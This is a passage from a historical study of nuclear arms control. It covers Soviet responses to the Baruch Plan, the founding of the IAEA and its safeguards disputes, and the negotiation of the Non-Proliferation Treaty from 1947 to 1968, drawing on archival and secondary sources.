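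The details caused trouble when Western diplomats turned the principles into a design for a control agency between March and September 1947. Goldschmidt recalls many sessions on whether the agency should own uranium still in the ground. The delegates decided that it would own the ore only once it was mined. He says the Western experts were completely won over to international management, while most of their governments still needed convincing. The Americans never considered going ahead without the Soviet Union, so the drafters knew their work was unrealistic.

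States outside the commission had reservations too. India approved the majority's proposals in substance but would not accept international ownership of uranium while oil remained in private hands. Sweden's delegate pointed out in a United Nations committee that the commission had never produced a draft convention, and that the only existing draft came from the minority.

Governments' other decisions suggest that they did not expect the plan to take effect. In February 1947 the wartime Allies signed peace treaties with Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Romania, each with a clause forbidding the defeated country to possess, make or test atomic weapons. Goldschmidt takes the clauses as proof that nobody still believed in a universal ban. They are weaker evidence than that, since victors often disarm the defeated whatever else they are planning, but a government confident of a universal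 ban would have had less need for them.

### The Soviet inspection offer of 1947

Gromyko made a much more serious proposal on 11 June 1947. States would keep their own mines and plants, and an International Control Commission would periodically send its own inspectors to visit them. The inspectors could enter any facility for mining, producing or storing atomic materials, check its accounts, weigh and analyse the materials, and demand explanations from governments. If they suspected a violation of the ban, they could carry out a special investigation. The commission would recommend penalties to the Security Council, where the veto still applied.

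In answer to written questions from the British delegate, Gromyko ruled out continuous inspection because "it would cease to be inspection and become supervision and management". Moscow had added the inspection its 1946 plan lacked, but Gromyko still insisted that the ban be in force before states concluded the agreement creating the inspectors.

The day after the proposal, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that it "deserves to be called a plan". He raised his estimate of the chance of a general agreement from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty, and thought the proposal would have had great influence a year earlier. The majority gave it only a few meetings and rejected it on 5 April 1948 by nine votes to two. Goldschmidt himself helped write the case against it, with experts from Britain, Canada and China. They argued that the scheme would neither prevent diversion nor find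 secret plants, that it lacked prompt enforcement, and that it was "completely unrealistic" to expect any nation to renounce the bomb without assurance that all others would be prevented from making it.

By 1986 he regretted this. He pointed out that 127 states without nuclear weapons had by then joined the NPT, doing what he had called unrealistic. The Soviet offer went further than the NPT by also covering uranium mines. He thought that he and his colleagues had been too taken with the idea of world government to see the merits of a more modest plan, and that they could not have guessed that Moscow would never again offer to open its territory as widely.

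The 1947 Soviet proposal resembled the NPT, but it required the only nuclear power to disarm before inspection of anyone began, whereas the NPT let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons while others accepted inspection. The experts were also right to worry about secret plants, since Iraq later hid much of its programme from periodic inspections. Goldschmidt concedes that the Soviet leaders may have made the offer because the precondition ensured that the West would refuse it.

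Potyarkin and Kortunov present the next Soviet proposals as further concessions. They say Moscow offered in September 1948 to introduce the ban and the controls at the same time, and in 1952 to accept permanent inspection. But the 1948 proposal covers these points in only a few lines, which recommend a ban and a control body without saying how the two would fit together.

### Why Moscow refused

Perhaps the terms of the American plan never mattered, because Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that it cost more in absolute terms than the American programme, even though the war had devastated the Soviet Union. The first Soviet reactor started up in the last week of December 1946, days before the vote. In a recollection quoted by the Wilson Center,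 Gromyko said forty years later that he was sure Stalin would never have stopped building his own bomb.

The timing shows that the Baruch Plan did not cause the Soviet programme, but it doesn't show that Stalin would have continued the programme whatever he was offered. A government unsure of getting a good deal has good reason to start work in the meantime, and it can also use a programme under way to bargain. Gromyko complicated his own testimony in his next sentence, where he said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If so, Stalin refused partly because he did not believe the offer.

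The main rival explanation is that the terms would have fixed American superiority in place. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made this argument inside the American government. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount, he said that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, which were that the Americans did not know how far its science had progressed or what uranium it had. The plan asked it to reveal both before Washington had decided whether to go ahead. Potyarkin and Kortunov similarly say that Moscow refused because the agency would have put Soviet atomic production under American control and let the United States collect military intelligence. Their work is propaganda and blames the entire arms race on Washington, but a private document supports their account on this point.

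The *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (November 1948), marked "approved", told Soviet delegates how to respond to a suggestion from some states that national quotas for mining and atomic production could break the deadlock. Delegates were to discuss quotas without agreeing to them. The directive warned that quotas would give the British and Americans a pretext to demand a control body, which, while there was no ban and the Americans had many bombs, would "certainly be turned into a tool of the Anglo-Americans against the USSR". Officials wrote this for their own diplomats, who did not need persuading, so it is decent evidence that the fear of one-sided inspection was sincere. It is weaker evidence that Moscow would have stopped its programme if the inspection had been fair.

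American conduct in the summer of 1946 may also have undercut the offer, though nothing in the cables from Molotov and Stalin quoted above suggests that it changed their minds. In July, while the commission was discussing how to abolish atomic weapons, the United States exploded two of them at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to test their effect on warships. The same month Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which shut other countries out of American atomic technology. But Gromyko had presented his plan in June, before either event, and the Soviet position afterwards became slightly more accommodating. The cables mention neither the tests nor the Act, although this is weak evidence because the two men were discussing UN tactics.

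Under the acceptance rule, a bomb programme raises the value of going alone, unequal terms lower the value of accepting, and provocative conduct lowers trust. All three explanations could be true, and the ideal evidence of which was decisive would be a record of what Stalin told Gromyko to accept in June 1946. If it contained terms on which Moscow would halt its programme, the American terms were probably to blame for the refusal. Instructions to keep talking until the bomb was ready would point to the decision of 1945. A change in instructions, or a faster programme, after July 1946 would point to American conduct.

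The published cables contain nothing like this. They start in October, four months after the refusal, and deal mainly with presentation. They also suggest that Stalin and Molotov left much unwritten. On 27 October Molotov cabled that he would speak about the veto, the bomb and arms reduction as he and Stalin had discussed during his recent visit, but the published documents include no transcript of that conversation. Gromyko's verdict dates from decades later and comes from a book by his son. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written relatively little on the Soviet side, so their study relies heavily on American sources.

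On this evidence, Stalin's 1945 decision to build the bomb looks like the most important reason for the Soviet refusal, mainly because no surviving document shows him considering a halt on any terms. The American terms also made refusal easy, because even a Soviet government willing to give up the bomb would have had good grounds to reject them.

### Britain voted yes and built a bomb

The effect of American conduct is clearer in the case of Britain, an ally. British scientists had started the first organised bomb project and later joined the Manhattan Project as junior partners. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. The Atomic Energy Act ended that collaboration. Although Britain had helped to build the bomb, the Act put it in the same legal position as every other country.

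In January 1947, a few weeks after voting for the Baruch Plan, Britain's Labour government secretly decided to make nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt links this decision directly to the US McMahon Act. He writes that the Act pushed other countries towards independent programmes, which was the opposite of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report's aim.

He is probably right that it mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation. Zaidi and Dafoe date the revival of the British project to the bombing of Japan in August 1945, a year before the Act. Britain also had motives that continued sharing would not have removed, including its standing as a great power and doubt that the United States would always protect it. But the Act did remove the best alternative to a national programme. With access to American designs and material, Britain might have chosen a smaller programme, or waited.

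The British government trusted the United States far more than Stalin did and supported its plan in public, but it still wanted its own bomb, and it tested its first in October 1952. This makes it harder to believe that better terms alone would have stopped the Soviet programme. It is also a reason to interpret the vote of December 1946 carefully, because the other members could not tell from Britain's yes vote what Britain was about to do.

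### Could any plan have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were so many obstacles that removing one or two would not have prevented failure. Clearer policymaking in Washington would not have been enough. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin died in the autumn of 1945 and more accommodating successors replaced him, or one where the two powers had equal forces and could make a symmetrical bargain.

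By mid-1946, they argue, the American administration had itself given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda. This fits Baruch's attitude: Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes him as believing that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't". By the spring of 1947 even Oppenheimer, whose ideas had inspired the plan, wanted to break off the talks because he was convinced that the Soviet Union would never lift its secrecy.

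Goldschmidt makes the best, though modest, case that a chance was missed. He suggests that if the West had taken the 1947 proposals as a basis for negotiation, the talks might have produced an early version of the NPT, with two nuclear powers holding small arsenals, before the hydrogen bomb arrived. He does not think that either power would have renounced the bomb in 1948, on the eve of the Soviet blockade of Berlin. He also argues that the American arsenal was then small enough to verify. The United States had about two dozen bombs in mid-1948 and could not have hidden a significant number.

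This last argument is weaker than it looks, because under a total ban even a handful of hidden bombs would matter. The idea of an early NPT is more plausible, because it would not have required anyone to disarm first. But it would have required Stalin to let foreign inspectors into his mines and reactors while he was racing to finish a weapon, and the West to accept a Soviet bomb that most of its officials thought was still years away. Neither seems likely, but nobody tried, and the majority refused even to negotiate on the 1947 text, so there is no record of how far Moscow would have moved.

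After more than 200 meetings, the commission reported on 17 May 1948 that it had reached an impasse. Its permanent members kept consulting, and approved the United Nations' *Interim Report on the Consultations of the Six Permanent Members* (1949) on 24 October 1949, eight weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

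## Atoms for Peace and the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1953 to 1962

By the end of 1953 the United States had lost its monopoly on nuclear weapons. Britain and the Soviet Union had both tested bombs, and in August the Soviet Union had exploded a device many times more powerful than its first. On 8 December President Dwight Eisenhower made a new offer in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. It required much less of both the United States and other countries than the Baruch Plan had.

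The State Department's internal *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) summarises Eisenhower's proposal. The governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, would give some uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to a new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency would store the material under guard and distribute it for peaceful uses, especially generating electricity in countries short of power. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small, and saw this as an advantage because the powers could start without first agreeing on worldwide inspection.

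Eisenhower's motives for the speech were mixed, as American officials admitted to each other. According to the State Department, the speech reflected a genuine wish to help other countries but also countered a successful Soviet propaganda campaign to ban nuclear weapons. With disarmament talks stalled, it offered a way to remove some nuclear material from the arsenals. Davenport (2022), in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, adds that Eisenhower hoped to press the Soviet Union into giving up enough material to limit its future arsenal.

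Equal contributions of bomb material favoured the United States, which had roughly ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. If one side has 1,000 units of material and the other has 100, giving up 20 units each takes 2% of the first side's stock and 20% of the second's. The offer was therefore attractive to a country with no bomb programme, but a rival had reason to be wary of it.

### Why Moscow objected and then joined

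The Soviet government first repeated its old demand that the great powers promise unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons, and it proposed alternating meetings on the agency with meetings on this ban. In April 1954 Molotov gave the Americans a memorandum with two better arguments. The first was that small contributions of nuclear material to the agency would not noticeably reduce anyone's arsenal. The second was that power reactors make bomb material as they run, so an agency that spread reactors would increase the world's supply of it.

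The second argument was correct, and American officials were unprepared for it. Fischer, in his history of the agency, quotes the American diplomat Gerard Smith, who had to explain to a doubtful Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that Molotov had been better informed than he was. When the Soviet side asked how the United States would stop stockpiles of bomb material from spreading, Smith and his colleagues could answer only that "ways could be found".

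The Soviet Union probably changed its position because it did not want to be left out. On 1 May 1954 the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. The United States began drafting a statute with Britain, Canada and France, and with the uranium producers Australia, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa. In November the Soviet Union dropped its demand that a ban come first. On 18 July 1955 it agreed to join the talks and offered the agency 50 kg of uranium-235, contained in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

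The historian David Holloway, in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, finds that Moscow hoped the agency would bring political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy worldwide. In July 1954 a commission under Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, reported that parts of Soviet nuclear physics were falling badly behind, partly because its scientists had no contact with foreigners.

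Under the acceptance rule, Moscow had less to gain by refusing in 1955 than in 1946. It had been able to block the Baruch Plan by staying out, but staying out in 1955 would have left it facing an agency run by the Americans and their allies alone. Soviet leaders did not need to trust American intentions any more than they had in 1946.

### Twelve governments draft a statute

The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil joined the original eight drafters in Washington on 27 February 1956. After eighteen sessions, all twelve approved a text on 18 April. James Wadsworth, who led the American delegation, told Dulles in a confidential report that most provisions passed unanimously (Wadsworth, 1956, *Report of the Chairman United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting*). A few important exceptions usually passed by nine votes to three, with India, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union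 in the minority.

The Soviet delegation brought amendments that would have left the agency with very little to do. It dropped some and recorded reservations on others.

| Issue | Soviet opening position | Outcome in April 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | The agency handles only token amounts | The agency may run a pool if the nuclear powers agree on one |
| Link to the United Nations | Control by the General Assembly and Security Council | Reports to both, to the Council only when appropriate |
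| Final authority | A General Conference of all members | A smaller Board of Governors; Soviet reservation |
| Money | A ceiling on the budget | No ceiling; Soviet reservation |
| Sovereignty | The agency must respect states' sovereign rights | The same duty, but subject to the statute; Soviet reservation |

In its other three reservations, the Soviet Union called for a Board seat for Communist China, membership open to every state, and a three-quarters majority for amending the statute. The Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin, was otherwise cooperative. He suggested the final vote on the whole text so that the twelve could announce a unanimous result.

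The Board mattered most, because it would approve safeguards agreements, appoint inspectors and judge whether a country had broken the rules. India devised the formula that settled its membership. Thirteen of the 23 seats would go to states chosen mainly for their nuclear technology or uranium production, with some regard to geography, and the General Conference would elect the other ten. Wadsworth assured Dulles that "at the very minimum" 13 members would side with the United States on important questions. His list adds up to 14 countries, and 12 votes were enough for a majority of the full Board.

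Washington had therefore created an international body without giving up much control. In 1946 Molotov had complained that without a veto the strongest power could outvote everyone else, and the United States could now do so on the Board. But he had less to fear from the Board, because it had no authority over a country that did not ask for its help.

### India's case against the inspectors

India's delegation raised three objections to the safeguards, and Wadsworth thought all three would weaken them.

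It first wanted the agency's right to inspect to come from separate agreements with each recipient rather than from the statute. Putting the right in the statute would hold every recipient to the same rules. Under separate agreements, a recipient could try to bargain the right away, and the agency would have a weaker bargaining position.

The second objection was to accounting for "source material", chiefly natural uranium. A reactor moderated with heavy water can run on natural uranium and make plutonium without an enrichment plant. India planned to use natural uranium in such a reactor, CIRUS, which Canada was helping it build. An exemption would have left this route to a bomb outside the agency's accounts.

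The third concerned plutonium. The draft let the agency demand any plutonium that a country had separated from spent fuel and did not need for an approved project. India claimed an unqualified right to store this plutonium at home, with only its plutonium accounts open to the agency.

When 82 states met in New York that September to complete the statute, Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme, made a political case for these objections. According to Fischer, Bhabha complained that the power over plutonium would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate every country that accepted help. He also objected to extending safeguards from the original fuel to whatever a country made from it. If a country imported fuel for its first reactor, the plutonium from that reactor would come under inspection, as would any plutonium made in a second reactor that ran on the first batch, and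 so on. India planned to build up its programme in this way, so one early request for help could have put the programme under inspection permanently.

The main argument was that inspection came with aid. A country with its own uranium and engineers would need no aid and so would not be inspected, even if it was making bombs. The countries that had to ask for help, most of them poor, would be inspected. India made the point to Washington again in March 1960, saying that newly independent countries would accept inspection of such an important industry only if the great powers submitted to the same system. It also pointed out that some countries were selling large amounts of uranium to others for military use with no controls.

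Bhabha was right about how the system worked. Belgium and Canada had supplied uranium for American bombs, and no inspector would track that uranium. The Americans argued that the agency was providing a service and could set conditions on it, which was reasonable but did not answer the complaint about reciprocity. Bhabha's argument about fairness could be sincere, but it also suited an Indian government that did not want to rule out building a bomb. The CIRUS reactor went into operation without agency inspectors, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test.

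He won limited concessions. India had already obtained wording that confined the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement", and in New York the French and Swiss delegations worked out a compromise on plutonium. The agency kept most of the powers the United States had wanted.

### What signing committed anyone to

The conference approved the statute on 23 October 1956, and 81 states, including the Soviet Union and India, signed it within three months. It came into force on 29 July 1957. No earlier American proposal on atomic energy had won nearly as much support.

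Wadsworth had already explained to Dulles why agreement might be easy to reach. He said a member did not have to contribute fissile material, take part in a pool, put its other nuclear deals under the agency or "accept any form of inspection". The only specific commitment was to pay a small assessment towards the administrative budget. The State Department's *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) supports his account. It let members offer as much fissile material "as they deem advisable" and store it themselves afterwards.

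Under the acceptance rule, such a signature reveals little about how much a government trusted the United States. Suppose, with invented payoffs again, that staying out is worth 4, joining an agency that delivers is worth 6, and joining one that delivers nothing is worth 3.9 because of the fee. The least trust needed to sign is then (4 − 3.9) / (6 − 3.9), or about 0.05, so even a government that thought the United States had a one in ten chance of keeping its word should have signed.

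How little membership required only partly explains why governments joined, because governments rarely fight for weeks over an organisation they expect to be useless. They fought hard over Board seats and inspection clauses because most of them thought they would soon want what the agency had to offer. In August 1955 some 1,500 delegates had attended a scientific conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and many had gone home believing that cheap nuclear electricity was close. Joining put a country in line for fuel and gave it a say in the rules, and it could decide later whether to accept the conditions. The decision to sign is therefore evidence that governments had hopes for the technology, but little evidence of whether they trusted the United States.

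The United States had been just as careful not to commit itself. During the Washington talks, the Indian delegate openly challenged the Americans to say how much material they would contribute. Wadsworth refused because he wanted to keep bargaining power over safeguards, but he advised Dulles to announce a substantial contribution in September. At the end of the New York conference, the United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235 and promised to match whatever other countries gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union promised up to 50 kg and Britain 20 kg.

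These figures ended the idea that the pool could serve as arms control. The agency later adopted 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount needed for a first bomb. By that measure, the American pledge was equivalent to about 200 bombs and the Soviet pledge to two.

### How bilateral deals overtook the pool

Only tiny amounts of the material ever reached Vienna, where the agency had its headquarters. The agency built no vault and hired no guards. Countries that wanted a reactor found it quicker, and no more expensive, to deal directly with a supplier. Nuclear power also developed much more slowly than the delegates at Geneva had expected, so there was less demand for fuel.

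American policy hurt the IAEA more than slow demand did. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to allow nuclear exports, and in May 1955 Turkey became the first country to conclude an agreement under the new law. By the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries. The standard research agreement let the recipient lease up to 6 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20%, which is too dilute for a practical bomb. The recipient promised to use it only for peaceful purposes and accepted American safeguards. Under most of the agreements, the IAEA was expected to take over inspections later.

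According to Fischer, many members of Congress preferred this arrangement because it let them choose the customers and keep American material away from the Soviet Union and its allies, whereas an international agency would have to serve any member. Competition with Moscow was another reason for it. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviet Union brought nuclear power to Asia first, "we shall have lost the battle". By 1968 the Soviet Union had agreements with 26 countries. It asked them to promise peaceful use and to return the spent fuel, which would have denied them the plutonium, but it required no inspections.

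In 1958 the United States also bypassed the agency on inspections. Six Western European countries, including France and West Germany, had formed their own atomic community, EURATOM. The United States wanted to help EURATOM build power reactors and agreed that it could apply its own safeguards to American material. The IAEA's first Director General, Sterling Cole, a former Republican congressman, protested directly to Eisenhower. The American representative on the Board, Robert McKinney, cabled that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished".

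Eisenhower and the State Department overruled them because they cared more about tying West Germany to its neighbours, and because EURATOM already had a working safeguards system while the IAEA had none. The decision kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also proved Bhabha's point, since industrial countries now inspected themselves. And it removed Moscow's best reason to support international inspection, which was to have someone other than West Germany's allies inspect West German plants.

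This is an awkward case for a study of credibility. The United States broke no promise, because the statute had never obliged it to use the agency. But it had built an institution that could have bound it and then left itself free to bypass it, so a government that had joined in the hope of getting fuel without depending on Washington still had to deal with Washington.

When Washington began moving its bilateral agreements under IAEA inspection in the 1960s, every partner except Japan at first objected strenuously. Fischer says they preferred American inspectors, whom they knew, to international officials who might come from a hostile country. Their preference is better evidence of trust in the United States than any vote for the IAEA statute, because these governments were choosing who would enter their laboratories. It also fits the transparency-security trade-off, in which the security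 risk of inspection depends on who learns the secrets. The partners eventually accepted IAEA inspection, mostly because they still needed American supplies.

### Five years to the first inspection

The agency's safeguards barely existed for its first few years. In June 1958 the Board voted 17 to 6 against an Indian proposal, which the Soviet Union supported, to postpone creating a safeguards division. It then spent 25 meetings on whether to recruit the division's first staff. Davenport notes that the agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding.

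Japan was the first country to accept agency safeguards, for a research reactor and three tons of natural uranium that Canada had supplied. The two governments wanted to get the safeguards system started. In January 1959 the Board approved special rules for this one reactor, by 16 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions. General rules took another two years, and they covered only reactors of up to 100 megawatts of heat, which in practice meant research reactors. When the draft rules came before the General Conference in 1960, 19 states voted against even taking note of them.

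The Board's rules for inspectors, from June 1961, show how uneasy governments still were. The agency had to give at least a week's notice of a normal inspection, naming the inspector and the items to be inspected. A country hiding material would have had plenty of time to move it. The host country could also reject an inspector, choose his point of entry and route, and send its own officials with him. Governments feared military and industrial spying, and they had never seen an international agency do anything like this.

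The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, five years after its founding, when inspectors went to Norway to verify the design of a research reactor that produced practically no power. That year the agency also agreed to apply safeguards to reactors in Pakistan, Yugoslavia and the Congo.

The United States meanwhile invited inspectors to three of its own research reactors and one power reactor to test procedures on different designs. It never included the plants that made its bombs. The United States gave up very little, and the reciprocity was slight, but Baruch had not offered it.

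At the 1956 conference on the agency's statute, Thailand, probably prompted by Washington, proposed a clause that would let any state ask the agency to inspect any of that state's own nuclear activities. Few delegates took the clause seriously, and Fischer recalls that the more cynical delegations thought it naive because no sane government would ask to be inspected. The drafters did not even specify who would pay for the inspections. It became the statute's most useful clause because, a decade later, it gave the agency a legal basis for inspecting countries that joined the NPT.

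### Did the help spread the bomb?

In *Inspectors for Peace*, a history that draws on the agency's archives, Elisabeth Roehrlich argues that the agency's two tasks, promoting nuclear technology and policing it, depended on each other, though they look contradictory. Countries joined because they wanted technical help, and this broad membership later gave safeguards a reach and legitimacy that a group made up only of great powers could not have given them. Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024) discuss her argument in *Roundtable Review 15-24*.

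The record to 1962 supports only the first half of this argument. Help attracted members, but only a handful had accepted inspection by then. Fischer reports that the Board had approved safeguards agreements with 32 states by June 1970, usually because a supplying country had made inspection a condition of its exports, and less because of the agency's broad membership. Roehrlich's argument better explains why the agency was available when the NPT required inspections. Buns also regrets that the book leaves out the nuclear industry. The omission matters for this period because importers were buying reactors directly from manufacturers, which left the agency with little to supply.

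Whether the help itself led to more weapons is a separate dispute, but American officials worried from the start that it would. While preparing for the 1956 conference, they recognised that success in promoting nuclear energy would make it harder to control, and they doubted that effective safeguards were technically possible. One task force estimated that a single chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, asked whether the United States should withdraw its offer. He decided against it because he expected other suppliers to take over and care less about the spread of weapons.

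In a 2009 statistical study, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from the second half of the twentieth century. He found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme, particularly if they also faced military threats. But a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors, so the agreements may be a result of that ambition.

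Other researchers have tried to separate dangerous help from harmless help. Matthew Kroenig found that sensitive assistance, such as help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design, predicted success in getting a bomb, while ordinary civilian cooperation did not. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a link between the IAEA's own technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle and the pursuit of weapons. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes attract the attention of foreign intelligence and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions.

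These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A power station that runs on imported fuel, a research reactor like CIRUS and a reprocessing plant carry very different risks, but a count of agreements treats them alike. The physics suggests that the type of help matters more than the amount. If so, one of the most dangerous acts of the period may have come at the Geneva conference in 1955, when France published the closely guarded method for separating plutonium from spent fuel. Any government could then read it without signing an agreement or promising anything in return.

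Hall's point about other suppliers is also hard to test with these data. Comparing countries that received help with countries that did not shows what might have happened if nobody had offered any. The United States could not have chosen that outcome in 1956, because the Soviet Union was already supplying reactors without asking for inspections.

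## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty bargain was negotiated, 1961 to 1968

By 1961 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and Ireland had spent several years urging the United Nations to stop the number from growing. That December the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for a treaty. States with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand over control of them or help others make them, and all other states would promise not to make or acquire them. The resolution let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas the Baruch Plan would have eventually required the United States to give up its bombs.

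The talks took place mainly in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which had five members from each alliance and eight non-aligned ones. France refused to take part. The United States and the Soviet Union chaired the committee jointly, so they could agree on a text before anyone else saw it. But they first had to settle what "control" of a nuclear weapon meant.

### The quarrel over NATO's nuclear weapons

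In the early 1960s the United States was promoting a multilateral force, a fleet of missile ships that NATO allies would own and crew together. The fleet would give West Germany a role in nuclear defence without giving it a bomb of its own. American officials thought the Irish formula allowed the fleet, because no missile could be fired without American consent. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to arm West Germany and wanted the treaty to forbid any German "access" to nuclear weapons.

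West German forces already had considerable access to American nuclear weapons. In June 1966 William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the committee that American allies could not store, transport or aim these weapons, or attach them to missiles. The U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a declassified official history, acknowledges that this was inaccurate. Allied forces could do most of these things, although the warheads stayed in American custody and had electronic locks. Washington had already dropped a draft ban on "physical access" after realising that the ban would outlaw much of what the United States was already doing.

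By September 1966 the West German government had stopped pressing for shared ships and missiles and wanted a say in nuclear planning instead, which a new NATO committee could provide. Washington was therefore willing to let the plan for a shared fleet lapse, but an American official told the Soviet embassy that a "public funeral" for it would do too much political damage.

The negotiators needed words that would rule out the fleet without mentioning alliances. In December they settled on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". The phrase covered NATO as a body and Britain as much as West Germany, so West Germany could not complain that the treaty singled it out. The United States gave up little by agreeing, because American law already forbade giving complete weapons to anyone.

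Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had agreed that the treaty would list only what it prohibited, which left much of what it allowed unstated. In April 1967 Foster gave the Soviet delegation the answers that the United States had given its worried allies. Under the American interpretation, the treaty would cover warheads but not the missiles and aircraft that carried them. It would not affect joint planning or the American weapons stationed in Europe. A fully federated Europe could inherit the British or French arsenal. The treaty would no longer apply once the allies decided to go to war. Foster asked for no reply but warned that an official Soviet objection would cause serious trouble. The Soviet delegate answered that unilateral interpretations could not bind his government, and declined to say whether they were correct.

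Each side gave up something it could do without. The United States gave up a proposed fleet that few allies still wanted, and the Soviet Union stopped trying to use the treaty against existing NATO arrangements, under which some 7,000 American warheads were stored in West Germany. In return, Moscow got a treaty commitment instead of the verbal assurances it had refused.

### From the August draft to the final text

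On 24 August 1967 the two chairmen presented identical drafts to the committee, both without a safeguards article. They added the article in January 1968 and revised the text in March and at the end of May.

| Subject and final article | Draft of August 1967 | Final text | Who sought changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards (III) | Blank | IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material in non-nuclear states | United States; EURATOM countries |
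| Peaceful technology (IV) | A right to use nuclear energy and exchange information | Adds equipment and materials, and a duty to help | Mexico |
| Peaceful explosions (V) | Mentioned in the preamble | A duty to make the benefits available | Mexico |
| Disarmament (VI) | Mentioned in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith | Mexico, Sweden, India |
| Reviews (VIII) | One conference, after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asks | West Germany, Japan, Sweden |
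| Duration (X) | Unlimited | 25 years, then a vote on extension | Italy, West Germany |
| Withdrawal (X) | Three months' notice | Unchanged | Sweden, Italy, West Germany |

The superpowers had planned some of these concessions. In May 1967 Foster wanted to hold back an article on peaceful technology and give it to the non-nuclear countries later, because he would rather they argued about that article than attacked inspection. The Soviet delegation pressed for the article, so it went into the August draft. Washington also told West Germany that it would accept stronger wording on peaceful uses, but wanted a non-aligned country to ask for it. The number of successful amendments therefore overstates how much the other countries influenced the superpowers.

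### Inspection and the fear of industrial spies

Moscow was at first willing to accept a treaty without inspections. Foster insisted on them, partly because the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty without them. By December 1966 the Soviet negotiators wanted safeguards too, but only from the IAEA, and only in countries without nuclear weapons.

This alarmed the industrial countries that would have to admit the inspectors. West Germany hoped to sell reactors abroad and feared that East European inspectors would steal its designs. American officials replied that a host could refuse inspectors of a particular nationality, and that two men had inspected the Yankee power reactor in Massachusetts in only two days. Vice President Hubert Humphrey told the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, that most of the information had already been published.

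West Germany's worry about inspections was mainly commercial, whereas Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off concerns military secrets. To reduce the commercial risk, the West Germans suggested that inspectors follow only the flow of fissile material and that instruments do as much of the work as possible. The treaty's preamble supports research into this approach, with instruments at "certain strategic points", which gave West Germany an argument for keeping inspectors out of the rest of a plant.

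But instruments could not make the burdens equal, because American, British, Soviet and French firms would escape the inspections that their competitors had to accept. A Japanese ambassador told Foster that his country had a historic phobia about "unequal" treaties, which foreign powers had imposed on it in the nineteenth century. Italian officials disliked what they called second-class status, and Prime Minister Aldo Moro worried that France would gain a unique position in Western Europe. Canada also complained of a commercial disadvantage.

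EURATOM, the Western European atomic community, complicated the problem because it already had its own inspectors. The West German ambassador warned that a treaty article that did not treat them as equivalent to the IAEA's would remove one of the community's foundations. The Soviet government saw EURATOM inspection as members of one military bloc checking each other. Egypt's delegate said that non-aligned countries could never accept IAEA inspection for themselves while EURATOM inspected Western Europe. India had made a similar complaint when governments were drafting the IAEA's statute.

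The Americans first proposed giving EURATOM and the IAEA three years to agree on how the IAEA would verify EURATOM's work. If they failed, IAEA inspection would apply automatically. The EURATOM countries called this a "guillotine", because the IAEA could just wait for the deadline to pass. It was also unclear how the IAEA would cope, since it had only 12 inspectors in March 1967.

Belgian diplomats found a better formula that summer. Each non-nuclear state would have to conclude an agreement with the IAEA, "either individually or in association with other States". EURATOM could then negotiate for its members without being named in the treaty, and its members could delay ratification until they were satisfied with the terms. Under the acceptance rule, this option to delay was insurance, because a bad agreement would leave them no worse off.

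The United States offered Moscow a version of this text in early November. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents, a Soviet diplomat said top officials in Moscow regarded it as an ultimatum. Moscow accepted the text in January 1968, after Washington had said it could make no further concessions. Under the final Article III, talks with the IAEA had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreements had to take effect within 18 months of the start of talks.

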